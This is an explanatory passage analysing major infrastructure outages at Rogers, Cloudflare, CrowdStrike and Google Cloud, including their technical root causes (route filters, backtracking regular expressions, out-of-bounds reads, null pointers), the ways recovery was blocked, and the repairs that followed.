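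Rogers was partway through a seven-phase upgrade of its core network, which carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. Distribution routers collect traffic from the customer side of the network and pass it to the core routers. They learn routes to the rest of the internet through BGP. Rogers used a second protocol, OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), to share routes between routers inside its own network. A policy filter on the distribution routers restricted what passed from BGP into OSPF and let through a set of old DNS addresses.

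At 4:43 a.m., in the sixth phase, Rogers staff deleted this filter while cleaning up the configuration. The filter had in effect limited the distribution routers to passing on the routes on a list. Without it, they sent full BGP routing tables into OSPF, and the core routers ran out of memory and processing power. The first failures came within two minutes. By 4:58 the excess routes had reached every core router, and Rogers' services had stopped across Canada.

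The filter was the only restriction on that path, but someone tidying the configuration could easily mistake its list of old addresses for a leftover permission that no longer did anything. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, although such a limit was a well-known precaution and could have let them survive the deletion. Xona therefore treats the missing limit as a separate fault. In the terms used for the bookshop, the deletion was the trigger and the missing limit was the latent defect.

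Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk. The company's risk formula factored in earlier successes, so the rating fell to medium for later phases and to low for the change that caused the outage. With a low rating, the change did not need extra scrutiny, approval from senior managers or a laboratory test. Xona considers this contrary to industry practice, which is to test such changes in a laboratory even when earlier ones have gone well.

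The formula counted success in earlier phases as if every phase were the same change. If an engineer makes the same change on fifty similar routers without trouble, the fifty-first is probably safe. But the phases of an upgrade are different changes. Success in the first five showed that Rogers could carry out those five, but it gave almost no evidence of what would happen without the filter, because the filter had been in place the whole time.

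Rogers struggled with repairs for much the same reason as Facebook. Its engineers reached their equipment through a management network that relied on the core network, and Rogers built a separate management network only after the outage. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Even the engineers' phones were on Rogers, so almost five hours after the outage began, the company sent SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites.

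Rogers' engineers also had trouble finding the cause, and needed about 14 hours to identify it. They could not read the failed routers' error logs at first, and Rogers had made several changes that night, which left two plausible causes. They concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, before looking at the distribution routers, which were flooding them. When they restored service, they limited how quickly phones could reconnect, a precaution they had learned from an outage in April 2021.

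Emergency calls failed partly because Rogers' radio towers were still transmitting. A phone that finds no signal from its own company may switch to another network to call 911, but many phones stayed connected to Rogers, which could not complete the call. Facebook's outage had the opposite problem, because its sites withdrew when it would have been better to stay.

After the outage, Rogers added limits to its routers, which Xona regards as fundamental to preventing a repeat. The details of such limits matter, as an outage at the Australian company Optus on November 8, 2023, shows. iTnews' *Optus attributes outage to bad router data from peer* reports that after a routine software upgrade, Optus received a large set of routing changes from another network that exceeded safety levels on its routers. About 90 routers then isolated themselves to avoid an overload, according to a later Optus statement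 quoted in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Technicians had to visit routers in person.

Optus thus had a form of the protection that Rogers lacked, but still lost its network. According to the Internet Society, a common safeguard limits the number of routes a router accepts from a neighbour. When the limit is exceeded, the router can issue a warning, but by default it also closes the connection. This default protects a network when one neighbour sends too many routes to one router, but if the same excess reaches 90 routers, it disconnects them all, just as the health check removed all of Facebook's sites. An operator who sets such a limit needs to decide what should happen if every router reaches it at once.

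### Looking for loops in advance

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since built BellJar, a test environment for finding circular dependencies (Meta, 2022). Engineers receive a set of virtual machines on which the operating system runs but all network traffic fails. They list the few outside services they believe their system needs to start, and BellJar restores access to only those. Then they follow their written recovery procedure to see whether the system comes back.

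BellJar starts each test with dependencies already switched off, including any that nobody thought to list. Switching them off one at a time to see what fails would take a thousand tests for a thousand possible dependencies, plus 499,500 more to test every pair, and would still miss the unlisted ones.

The tests turned up dependencies the engineers had not known about. Tools everywhere relied on DNS, which many engineers treated like a part of their own machine. A routine upgrade of a programming language had made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Permission checks had made some emergency tools depend on the company's web front end, which would be down in the kind of outage the tools were for. Meta has been changing many of its tools to accept numerical addresses when DNS is down.

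Each team tests only what its own system needs directly, so no single test would find the four-step loop above. Meta combines the results into one graph and looks for loops there. It found that this graph differed from the one it had built by observing which systems communicate in normal operation, so everyday traffic does not reliably show what a repair will need.

*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, June 2026) describes a fault in a scheduler, the system that starts and stops programs in a Meta data centre. The scheduler keeps its records in a small database, and by mistake one scheduler had come to control the database it depended on. When a new software version wrongly shut down programs that were running, it shut down this database too. This disabled the scheduler and, with it, the usual means of reversing the update.

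Engineers recovered by using BellJar's tools to start the scheduler by hand, with the faulty code switched off. The staged rollout had confined the update to one data centre, and engineers had already moved users elsewhere. Meta had been checking for this kind of loop for years, but its checks missed this one. It avoided a larger outage because it had also prepared for the checks to fail.

### What was on record, and why the change may be hard to undo

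In the Rogers outage, the configuration that staff were editing contained both the filter and the instruction it restricted. An engineer or an AI agent who asked what the instruction would do without the filter could have worked out that far more routes would reach the core. They could also have seen from the core routers' settings that there was no limit on routes, though another team may have managed those settings. Probably no one had recorded how many routes a core router could take before crashing, but a laboratory test would have shown it. The change's low risk rating made that test optional, and it could have misled an agent as easily as a person.

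In the Facebook outage, whoever ran the command could have read about fewer of the dependencies beforehand. The rule that made the name servers withdraw was deliberate, so it must have been in their code or settings, and it is graded as a fact held elsewhere. The same is probably true of the tools' need for DNS. The bug in the audit tool was in code that someone could have read, but evidently nobody had noticed it, and only testing the tool with a dangerous command was likely to expose it. The weakness of the out-of-band network cannot be graded because Facebook never explained it.

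Both companies could have seen that a repair might be difficult without foreseeing the exact failure. Undoing a network change usually means sending another command, which needs a path to the equipment. If the change removes that path, the person who made it may know exactly what went wrong and still be unable to fix it remotely. A person can still travel to the building, but an AI agent can't, and the change may also stop the agent if it runs on the systems it is changing.

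It makes sense to test the recovery route before making a change. Break-glass access, an emergency route for when the normal tools or logins fail, is useful only if it avoids the system under repair. Cloudflare spent part of 2026 improving its own. The automatic reversal that Google's engineers recommend can also run on the router itself, where a timer undoes the change unless an engineer confirms it, even if the connection is lost. Rogers had not set this up, and Xona is unsure whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. It might not have, because the core took up to two minutes to begin failing, and an engineer who saw no problem in the first minute could have confirmed the change and cancelled the timer.

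## A firewall rule that exhausted every processor

On July 2, 2019, a new rule in Cloudflare's web application firewall left the company's machines with almost no processor time for web traffic for 27 minutes, though they stayed connected to the internet throughout the outage. The firewall inspects requests to customers' websites and blocks those that look like attacks. Cloudflare's engineers wanted the rule to catch more cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to pass a harmful script to visitors' browsers.

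The rule ran on the same processor cores that handled all other web traffic, so a few slow requests could delay requests to any website on the machine. Suppose a core receives 1,000 requests per second and each needs half a millisecond, which keeps the core busy half the time. If a new rule adds 100 milliseconds to one request in a hundred, those ten requests add a full second of work every second, and the core now has 1.5 seconds of work each second. A queue builds up, and the other 990 requests wait in it even though the rule takes almost no time to check them.

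For Microsoft's gateway, *k* was the number of requests each server could handle. Cloudflare's rule lowered *k* on every machine within seconds, so no unaffected machines could take over the traffic. Visitors saw an error page because the front-line servers still had free cores but could not reach the overloaded processes behind them. Cloudflare (2019) reported the same day that traffic had fallen by 82 per cent at the worst point.

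### How a short pattern creates so much work

Firewall rules often describe suspicious text with regular expressions, patterns that a program called an engine compares with the text. A dot in a pattern matches any single character, and `.*` matches any number of characters, including none. Graham-Cumming reduces the critical part of the rule to `.*.*=.*`, which means anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything. The second "anything" is redundant because two in a row match the same text as one.

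Cloudflare's engine, PCRE, worked by backtracking. It tries one way of dividing the text among the parts of the pattern, and if that fails it returns to its most recent choice and tries the next option. Each `.*` begins by taking as much text as it can. For the string `x=x`, the engine tries these divisions before it finds the equals sign where it needs it:

| Attempt | First `.*` takes | Second `.*` takes | What comes next | Equals sign? |
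|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x=x` | nothing | end of string | no |
| 2 | `x=` | `x` | end of string | no |
| 3 | `x=` | nothing | `x` | no |
| 4 | `x` | `=x` | end of string | no |
| 5 | `x` | `=` | `x` | no |
| 6 | `x` | nothing | `=` | yes |

The last `.*` then takes the final `x`. Graham-Cumming ran this in a debugger, which counted 23 steps, and then added more x's after the equals sign. With *n* characters after the sign, the engine tries (n + 2)(n + 3)/2 divisions, and the formula n² + 7n + 15 gives every step count he reports.

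| *n* | Divisions tried | Steps reported | n² + 7n + 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 23 | 1 + 7 + 15 = 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 33 | 4 + 14 + 15 = 33 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 9 + 21 + 15 = 45 |
| 20 | 253 | 555 | 400 + 140 + 15 = 555 |

Three counts determine a formula of this kind, so the fourth count tests it. For 1,000 characters, the formula gives just over a million steps.

A string of twenty x's with no equals sign takes 4,067 steps, more than seven times as many as the slightly longer string that matches. The engine has to try every division before it can report failure, then start again from each later character, because a match could start anywhere. That makes (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 divisions, or 1,771 for twenty characters. At about 2.3 steps each, close to the 2.2 of the matching case, they account for the reported total. The number of steps now grows with the cube of the length, so a string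 twice as long takes about eight times as many. In the full rule, a match could begin only at certain items, such as a quotation mark or a digit, so the number of steps depended partly on how many of these a request contained.

Cloudflare's *Making the WAF 40% faster* (2020) explains that almost all requests are harmless and match no rule, so the firewall has to run most of its thousands of rules on nearly every request.

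The same article calls the faulty rule's running time exponential, but the step counts do not multiply with each extra character. *On the Complexity of the Matching Problem of Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (Kumabe and Uezato, 2026) classes the core pattern as quadratic, meaning that the work grows with the square of the text's length, which is true from a single starting point. According to the paper, many people think avoiding exponential patterns is enough. In 2016, however, a pattern that was not exponential took down Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, for 34 minutes. It made about 200 million checks on a run of 20,000 characters.

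### Engines that do not backtrack

In 1968, Ken Thompson published a method that avoids the problem by reading the text once and keeping a list of every place in the pattern that it could have reached. With `.*.*=.*` and `x=x`, the list starts with the first two wildcards. Reading the `x` doesn't change the list. Reading the `=` adds the third wildcard, which can match an empty string, so the pattern has already matched and the engine can stop. For twenty x's with no equals sign, the engine updates a list of two places twenty times, whereas backtracking takes 4,067 steps.

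The work is at most proportional to the length of the pattern times the length of the text. Google's engine RE2 guarantees this limit but, according to *Efficient Matching of Some Fundamental Regular Expressions with Backreferences* (2025), leaves out some features that other engines offer. One is the backreference, which requires text that the pattern matched earlier to appear again. A list of places isn't enough to check this, because the engine must also store which text it matched. Kumabe and Uezato found a fast method for patterns that use one backreference once. They also showed that no such method exists for some patterns with more backreferences, if certain widely used but unproven assumptions hold.

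Other security tools still accept these patterns. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) examined more than 11,000 rules for Snort, an intrusion detection system, and found 45 previously undocumented weaknesses caused by backreferences.

### Why each check passed

An engineer merged the new rule at 13:31 UTC, after a reviewer approved it. An automatic system built and tested the rules at 13:37 and began deploying them at 13:42. The change had a ticket, a deployment plan and a rollback plan, and everyone followed the procedure.

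The engineers deployed the rule in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall runs a rule on real traffic and logs what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. This lets them count false alarms before the rule can block legitimate requests. But the firewall still has to run the rule to find out what it matches, so simulate mode doesn't protect against a rule that uses too much processor time.

The tests had the same gap. They sent a huge collection of requests through the firewall and checked that it stopped the attacks and let the rest through, but they did not measure processor use. The suite also took no longer to run with the new rule, so comparing running times would not have revealed the problem. Graham-Cumming does not explain this, but short test requests could account for it. By the formula above, a thousand strings with 20 characters each after the equals sign take 555,000 steps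 in total, about half as many as one string with 1,000 characters there.

Weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a protection that would have helped stop a regular expression from using too much processor time. They were reorganising the firewall's code to reduce its processor use, and on ordinary days they may have succeeded. In the report's terms, the missing protection was a latent defect and the rule was the trigger, although the rule itself was also faulty.

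Finally, the written procedure allowed engineers to send a rule everywhere at once, even when there was no emergency. Quicksilver, the system that distributes Cloudflare's settings, was handling about 350 changes per second and got 99 per cent of them to every machine in the world within 2.29 seconds. The first alert came three minutes after deployment began, too late for anyone to limit how far the rule spread.

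### Five minutes without a login

The engineers first suspected a new kind of attack. By 14:00 they had processor data from a live machine that showed the firewall was responsible, and at 14:02 someone proposed a "global terminate", a built-in command that switches off one component worldwide.

Cloudflare's engineers could not log in to the internal control panel to send the command. The panel checks users through Access, Cloudflare's own product, which was down along with everything else that passed through the overloaded machines. The engineers could not reach the ticket system or the build system either. There was a bypass, but staff seldom used it and had little training in it. Some engineers later found that they had also lost access because a security feature disables the credentials of people who don't use the control panel often. This is reasonable on most days, but it also locks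 out people who may be needed only in a rare emergency.

A team member sent the command at 14:07, and by 14:09 traffic and processor use were back to normal. The lockout had delayed the fix by about five minutes, while finding the cause had taken fifteen minutes from the first alert. Facebook's engineers needed hours to get back in, but Cloudflare's machines could still receive commands, so its engineers only had to get one person past the login.

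Customers also could not use Cloudflare's dashboard or API to change their settings during the outage, because both ran through the same machines.

The official rollback plan would have been slower than the global terminate because it required two builds of the firewall. One build and test run that afternoon had taken about five minutes, so two would probably have taken ten, and the engineers would first have needed to reach the build system. The terminate switched off the whole component, which disabled all of Cloudflare's managed rules for 45 minutes, including the harmless ones. The company's other protections kept working. The team then moved paying customers' traffic out of one city, tested its diagnosis and its fix there on part of the remaining traffic, and switched the rules back on at 14:52.

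Cloudflare published seven repairs after the outage, and none dealt with staff logins. Staff again couldn't reach some tools during the company's outages in late 2025. Cloudflare built backup ways to log in to 18 key services only after those outages, and it rehearsed them with more than 200 staff on April 7, 2026.

### The case for speed, and the repairs

Cloudflare had good reason to distribute firewall rules quickly. When researchers find a weakness in common software, someone often publishes a working example of the attack soon afterwards, and a firewall rule can protect websites until their owners install a fix. In May 2019, Cloudflare had used its fast distribution to protect customers against a weakness in Microsoft's SharePoint. A release process that took hours or days would have given attackers more time to exploit it.

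This argument does not apply to the July 2 rule, which was a minor improvement. The rule ran in simulate mode, where it blocked no attacks, so customers gained no protection from receiving it in two seconds instead of two hours. A slow start could delay protection if an urgent rule had to pass through simulate mode before it began blocking. But the firewall team had handled 476 change requests in the previous 60 days, about one every three hours. Most were probably not emergencies, so the fast route had become the usual one even for routine changes.

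Cloudflare decided to release ordinary rules in stages and keep the immediate route for active attacks. According to its *WAF changelog overview*, Cloudflare now runs new rules for a week in a mode that only logs matches, then lets them block. Emergency rules can skip this schedule. Logging has the same limitation as simulate mode, and people write emergency rules in a hurry, so the firewall still needs protection that does not depend on the release schedule.

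The engineers restored the lost protection within days. They also checked all 3,868 managed rules by hand for other patterns that might backtrack too much, and planned to add performance measurements to the tests. The most thorough repair was to replace PCRE that same month with an engine modelled on RE2. A badly written pattern can still waste some processor time, but the new engine guarantees linear time, so the waste no longer grows with the square or cube of the request's length.

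Cloudflare measured no difference in total processor use after switching to the new engine, and the slowest requests became faster. But the engine needed a store of patterns that many tasks could share, and the first version used a "staggering" amount of memory, which the machines also needed for other work. The engineers fixed this by tuning the store. In March 2021 Cloudflare (2021) began replacing the entire firewall with one written in another programming language, Rust.

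### What a reader of the rule could have found

The rule's author could have suspected it without running it, because the dangerous part was visible in the text. Brackets separated the two wildcards in the original, which made the repetition harder to see, but there were published warnings about such forms. Davis, Coghlan and colleagues (2018) mention existing rules of thumb for recognising risky patterns, and *Static Detection of DoS Vulnerabilities in Programs that use Regular Expressions* (2017) describes an automatic analysis that looks for patterns with quadratic or worse running times.

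Suspicion is a weak guide, though, because so many patterns look suspicious. In *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026) ran five ReDoS detectors on more than 3,000 patterns, most of them from RegexLib, an online collection that programmers copy from. The detectors mostly disagreed. Of the patterns that were flagged, 74 per cent were flagged by only one detector, and only five patterns were flagged by all five. Some tools also missed textbook cases. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used four detectors on code written by ChatGPT, and they flagged about a third of its patterns. Many of these are probably harmless in use, since a risky pattern does no damage if the engine is safe, the text is trustworthy or a time limit applies, and a reviewer who saw a warning on every third rule would soon stop reading them.

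Whether a warning about a pattern matters depends on the code that runs the pattern. Cloudflare's firewall used a backtracking engine and no longer had a limit on processor time, and both facts were visible in its code. The engineer who wrote the rule was on the firewall team and could presumably read that code, but an accidental deletion is easy to miss. People who remembered the limit had no reason to check that it was still there.

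An AI agent can make this kind of check quickly. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, examined a library that identifies visitors' browsers. Codex found a slow pattern, traced how text from a web request reached it, and checked whether anything limited the text's length. Before reporting the fault, it ran a test input and saw the match slow down. One example does not show how often agents succeed, but the same steps would have suited Cloudflare's rule.

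No one had recorded how much processor time the rule used on real requests, and someone had to run it to find out. A rough test needs only one computer and a few long strings. If doubling a string's length doubles the matching time, the pattern is probably safe on that kind of text, but if the time increases four or eight times, the pattern is dangerous. The tester has to choose strings that make the engine backtrack, and reading the pattern first helps with this. Such a test would not have shown how many real requests were slow enough to matter. To learn that, Cloudflare could have run the rule in simulate mode in a single city and measured processor use.

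## Data files that crashed the programs reading them

Cloudflare's 2019 firewall rule used up processor time, but the programs running it worked as designed. In three later outages, new data made a program fail outright. CrowdStrike's update of July 19, 2024, crashed Windows computers. A policy with blank fields crashed part of Google Cloud on June 12, 2025. On December 5, 2025, a setting that switched off a test tool broke websites behind Cloudflare.

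All three programs had a defect in code that no earlier data had caused to run, so Google and CrowdStrike had both released their code in stages without trouble. Google's code had been in place for two weeks before it crashed, CrowdStrike's for almost five months and Cloudflare's for many years.

Data can pass every check and still make a program fail if the checks allow values that the program can't handle. In the bookshop, suppose engineers set cache sizes with a tool that accepts any whole number from 1 to 16, but Shipping can read only a single digit. Any size from 10 to 16 would pass the checks and then make Shipping fail. The shop could run for years on sizes of 2 and 4 without anyone discovering the problem.

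### How CrowdStrike sends out new detections

CrowdStrike's Falcon product includes a sensor, a program on each customer's computer that watches for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates it. New versions of the sensor contain code and go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, which the sensor uses to recognize new kinds of attack, did not go through these stages. Customers who held back new sensor versions still received new content as soon as everyone else did.

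CrowdStrike's engineers create the content by filling in template types, which are part of the sensor's code and have fixed sets of fields. In each field, they enter a pattern for the sensor to look for or a wildcard that matches anything. A filled-in template type is called a template instance. A program called the Content Validator checks the instances, and CrowdStrike then sends them to customers' computers in a channel file. There, a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter compares the patterns with data about what the computer is doing.

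### Twenty-one fields and twenty inputs

On February 28, 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which added a template type for attacks that use named pipes, a way for Windows programs to pass data to one another. The file that defined this template type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied the interpreter with only 20 inputs, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mismatch did no harm as long as every instance had a wildcard in field 21, because a wildcard matches any value and the interpreter didn't need to fetch the missing input.

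| Date in 2024 | Step | Content of field 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 12 automated test cases | Wildcard |
| March 5 | Stress test | Wildcard |
| March 5 | First instance sent to customers | Wildcard |
| April 8 to 24 | Three more instances | Wildcard |
| July 19 | Two more instances | A specific pattern in one of them |

The 12 test cases checked that typical suspicious activity produced the right alerts. Their channel file had manually chosen contents, with a wildcard in field 21 of every instance. The stress test used an instance that matched any value, which is a sensible way to check whether many matches slow the computer down, but a pattern that matches everything cannot reveal that an input is missing. CrowdStrike also puts each sensor version through Microsoft's certification programme, which tests it with the channel files current at the time, and none of those used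 field 21 either.

The validator let the July instance through because it checked instances against the definitions file, which wrongly listed 21 fields. A pattern in field 21 therefore passed as valid.

CrowdStrike trusted the new instances because of the March stress test, the validator and the success of the four earlier instances. That success was good evidence about the first 20 fields but provided none about field 21. Rogers had similarly relied on earlier successes when it lowered its risk rating after each successful phase of its upgrade.

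### Reading past the end of a list

The sensor keeps its inputs in an array, a row of equal slots in the computer's memory. Each slot takes up 8 bytes and holds the address at which the program can find one input. To find slot *i*, counting from zero, the program calculates

address of slot *i* = start of the array + 8 × *i*.

In a small version, the array starts at address 1000 and has two slots, but an instance calls for a third input. The program keeps a record of the first input immediately after the array, and that record begins with the input's length, 106.

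| Slot | Address | What the memory contains | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 1016, the address of the first input's record | Reads the first input |
| 1 | 1008 | 1032, the address of the second input's record | Reads the second input |
| 2 | 1016 | 106, the length of the first input | Looks for a third input at address 106 and fails |

The formula gives an address for slot 2 even though the array has no such slot, and the memory there holds the value 106. The program then treats 106 as an address, but no memory is available there, so the read fails.

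The real array had 20 slots, so the program looked for the 21st input 8 × 20 = 160 bytes after the start. The memory contents that CrowdStrike published from one crashed computer closely resemble the small version. The first input's record begins 160 bytes after the start of the array, so the sensor seems to have read that input's length, along with some leftover bytes, as an address. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) independently analysed crash reports from customers' computers and found the failure at the same instruction.

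Before using the address, the sensor checked only that it was not zero, the value programs use to mark an empty slot. It needed a bounds check, which allows a read only if *i* < *n*, where *i* is the slot's index, counting from 0, and *n* is the number of slots. With 20 slots, this check would have allowed a read of the 20th input (19 < 20) but blocked a read of the 21st (20 < 20 is false), and the computer would have kept running.

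When an ordinary program reads an invalid memory address, only that program crashes. But this part of the sensor was a driver in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls the whole machine, so Windows stopped the computer when the driver made this error. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from faulty content, but according to Windows' description of the error, a program's error handling cannot protect against it.

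Security companies accept this risk because, as Microsoft explains, a kernel driver can observe the whole system and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. It may also be faster, and it is harder for an attacker with administrator rights to disable.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike released the channel file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were offline for the whole of that time escaped. The withdrawal did not help computers that had already crashed, for the following reasons:

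1. The sensor had saved the channel file on the computer's disk, where it remained after a restart.
2. The driver loaded early in start-up, as CrowdStrike intended, and read the saved file.
3. The next time Windows notified the driver about a named pipe, the driver tried to read the 21st input and crashed the computer again.
4. A computer that keeps crashing as it starts has little chance to download a corrected file.

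Many computers restarted endlessly or ended up in recovery mode (Geller, 2026). Someone had to start each one in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. Facebook's engineers also had to make repairs in person in 2021, but they had a limited number of data centres to visit, while CrowdStrike's customers had millions of computers.

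Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. The harm was disproportionate because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines, banks, hospitals, stock markets and emergency services had trouble, and Geller puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. By the afternoon of July 29, ten days after the outage, the number of Windows sensors online had returned to about 99 per cent of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week.

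### Six findings and their repairs

CrowdStrike listed six findings, with one or more repairs for each.

| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of inputs when CrowdStrike built the sensor | The build tool makes this comparison, from July 27 |
| The interpreter had no bounds check for these inputs | CrowdStrike added one on July 25 and corrected the sensor to supply 21 inputs, with a fix for existing versions due by August 9 |
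| Tests covered too few kinds of pattern | Automated tests put a specific pattern in every field of every template type |
| The validator checked for 21 inputs when the sensor supplied 20 | The validator allows only a wildcard in field 21, and a general check against the inputs actually supplied was due by August 19 |
| CrowdStrike did not test each new instance in the interpreter | It now tests every instance before release |
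| Instances went to all customers without stages | Releases start with a canary and spread to larger groups, and customers can choose when and where to accept them |

Any of these fixes except the staged release would probably have prevented the crash by itself. A staged release would have limited the crash to the first group of computers. Testing every instance and releasing it in stages are the most useful fixes for the future because they can reveal faults that nobody has thought to look for, while comparing fields and inputs finds only one kind of mistake.

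As with Cloudflare's firewall rules, a staged release delays protection, and the delay matters most when an attack is already spreading. But the July 19 update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would have done customers little harm.

### Moving security software out of the kernel

CrowdStrike's repairs do not protect Windows from mistakes by other security companies. A week after the outage, Microsoft recommended keeping only a small part of a security product in the kernel, to collect data and block attacks. The rest, including the code that reads content files, can run as an ordinary program, which Windows can restart after a crash. Microsoft later told security companies they would have to release updates gradually.

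Microsoft also began building a way for security products to work without kernel code of their own. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for selected companies. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* announced the general release for Windows 11. Windows now reports activity such as file changes and program starts to the security product, which can tell Windows to block it. Windows also has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the computer if a product causes a problem during start-up. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates* describes plans for a related feature, quick machine recovery, which companies' IT administrators would fully control.

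CrowdStrike plans to support the new platform in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. Its technology chief said the platform would "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so Falcon will apparently keep a driver in the kernel. That driver might still be able to crash a computer in the same way, depending on which part of Falcon reads the channel files. The announcement does not specify which part will read them.

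There are technical reasons to move slowly. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows' design, told Geller that a kernel driver can stop a malicious program before it does anything, while an ordinary program may be notified too late. A security product may also be easier for malware to switch off if both run with the same privileges. Microsoft's platform addresses the first problem by having Windows itself do the blocking, but it is too new for anyone to know how well it works against determined attackers.

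If the interpreter had read the July file outside the kernel, it would still have tried to read a 21st input, crashed, restarted and perhaps crashed again. The computer would have stayed on without some of its protection. For a hospital, that is much better than a blank screen, but it could go unnoticed for longer.

### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

The Google Cloud crash happened on Google's own servers, which its engineers could still reach. Programs use Google's services by sending requests to its APIs. A program called Service Control checks that each request has permission and stays within the customer's quota, the amount of a service that the customer may use. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a database there. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies policy changes to every region almost instantly.

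On May 29, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it one region at a time. The code caused no problems at first because no policy yet used the new checks. On June 12, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a new policy entered the database with some fields unintentionally blank. The policy reached every region within seconds, the new code ran on it, and Service Control crashed around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), which contains a customer's full copy of Google's incident report, attributes the crash to a null pointer.

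A null pointer is an address of zero, which marks an empty slot. Suppose a policy should limit a customer to 1,000 requests a minute. The program uses an address to find the limit, then compares the limit with the number of requests. If the limit is blank, the address is zero, and the program will crash when it tries to use that address unless the code handles that case. Google's new code had no instructions for handling it. CrowdStrike's driver did check for an address of zero, but it crashed on an address that was wrong but not zero.

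Service Control restarted after each crash, read the same policy and crashed again. Customers' requests failed even when the service they wanted was working, because nothing could approve them. Google's engineers began investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The new code included a switch to turn off the new checks, which Google calls a red button. The engineers had it ready after about 25 minutes and had rolled it out everywhere within 40.

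Smaller regions recovered first. Full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in us-central1, one of the larger regions, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the policy database. Waiting email programs had overloaded Exchange's servers in a similar way. The copies had no randomised exponential backoff, which would have made each one wait a random and increasingly long time before trying again. Engineers limited how many copies could start at once and sent some of the traffic to other databases.

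The outage also took down the system behind Google's public status page, so the company did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

It is unclear whether a person saw the blank fields before they spread. thenote.app's *RESOLVED* (2025), a copy of Google's preliminary report, attributes the outage to an invalid automated quota update. The full report mentions a policy change but doesn't identify who or what made it. If an automated job wrote the policy, only another program could have caught the mistake in the seconds before it reached every region.

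### Switches and safe defaults

Google's red button, prepared in advance, shortened the outage considerably. CrowdStrike could not have used one in the same way, because the crashed computers could not receive commands. Since a red button helps only after the harm has begun, Google promised to put changes to critical programs behind feature flags. These settings keep new code off by default and let engineers turn it on one project and region at a time, starting with internal projects.

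Google's incident report states that a flag would have led engineers to find the fault in staging, the test environment. That would be true if someone had tried a policy with blank fields there. If they had tested only complete policies, the new checks might have worked in staging, and Google might have turned them on everywhere before the faulty policy arrived. Google also promised to copy data between regions gradually, which seems more reliable because it would have limited the harm even if nobody had thought of blank fields.

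Google also promised to let Service Control fail open, which means that when a check breaks, requests go through without it. Skipping a quota check for half an hour does little damage, but skipping a permission check could let a stranger read a customer's data. Service Control performs both kinds of check, so Google has to separate them before it can safely decide which ones to skip, and it plans to divide the program into modules.

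### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

Cloudflare's outage on December 5, 2025, also began with a switch that its engineers had used safely before. That week, researchers had disclosed a serious weakness in React, a popular set of tools for building websites, and Cloudflare was adjusting its firewall to protect customers. The firewall holds part of each request in memory while it looks for attacks. Engineers were raising the limit on how much it holds from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and they released this change gradually.

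During the rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a setting in the global configuration system. They were releasing the larger size gradually, but the global configuration system has no stages, and the setting reached the whole network within seconds, according to Cloudflare (2025).

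Customers' requests passed through the same list of firewall rules that the test tool used. Most rule actions are simple, such as blocking or logging a request, but "execute" makes the firewall work through another list of rules. Cloudflare tests new rules by placing them in such a list. To turn the tool off, engineers applied a killswitch, which disables a rule quickly, to the rule that led to the test list. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the killswitch on an "execute" rule before.

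| Action of the rule | Killswitch off | Killswitch on |
|---|---|---|
| Block, log or skip | Normal operation | Used in earlier incidents |
| Execute | Normal operation | First used on December 5 |

The failure took place inside Cloudflare's older proxy, the program that relays requests between visitors and websites. It went as follows:

1. When an "execute" rule runs normally, the proxy records the action and creates an object that will hold the results of the second list.
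2. With the killswitch on, the proxy correctly skipped the second list, so it did not create the object. The record still showed the action as "execute".
3. A later part of the code checked the action, found "execute" and tried to put the results in the object.
4. The object did not exist, so the code stopped with an error, and the visitor received an error instead of the website.

The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. It affected customers who were still on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare served, and almost every request to their websites failed. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50, but engineers did not reverse the setting until 09:11, and the reversal took about a minute to spread. Cloudflare attributes part of the delay to staff having trouble reaching their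 tools.

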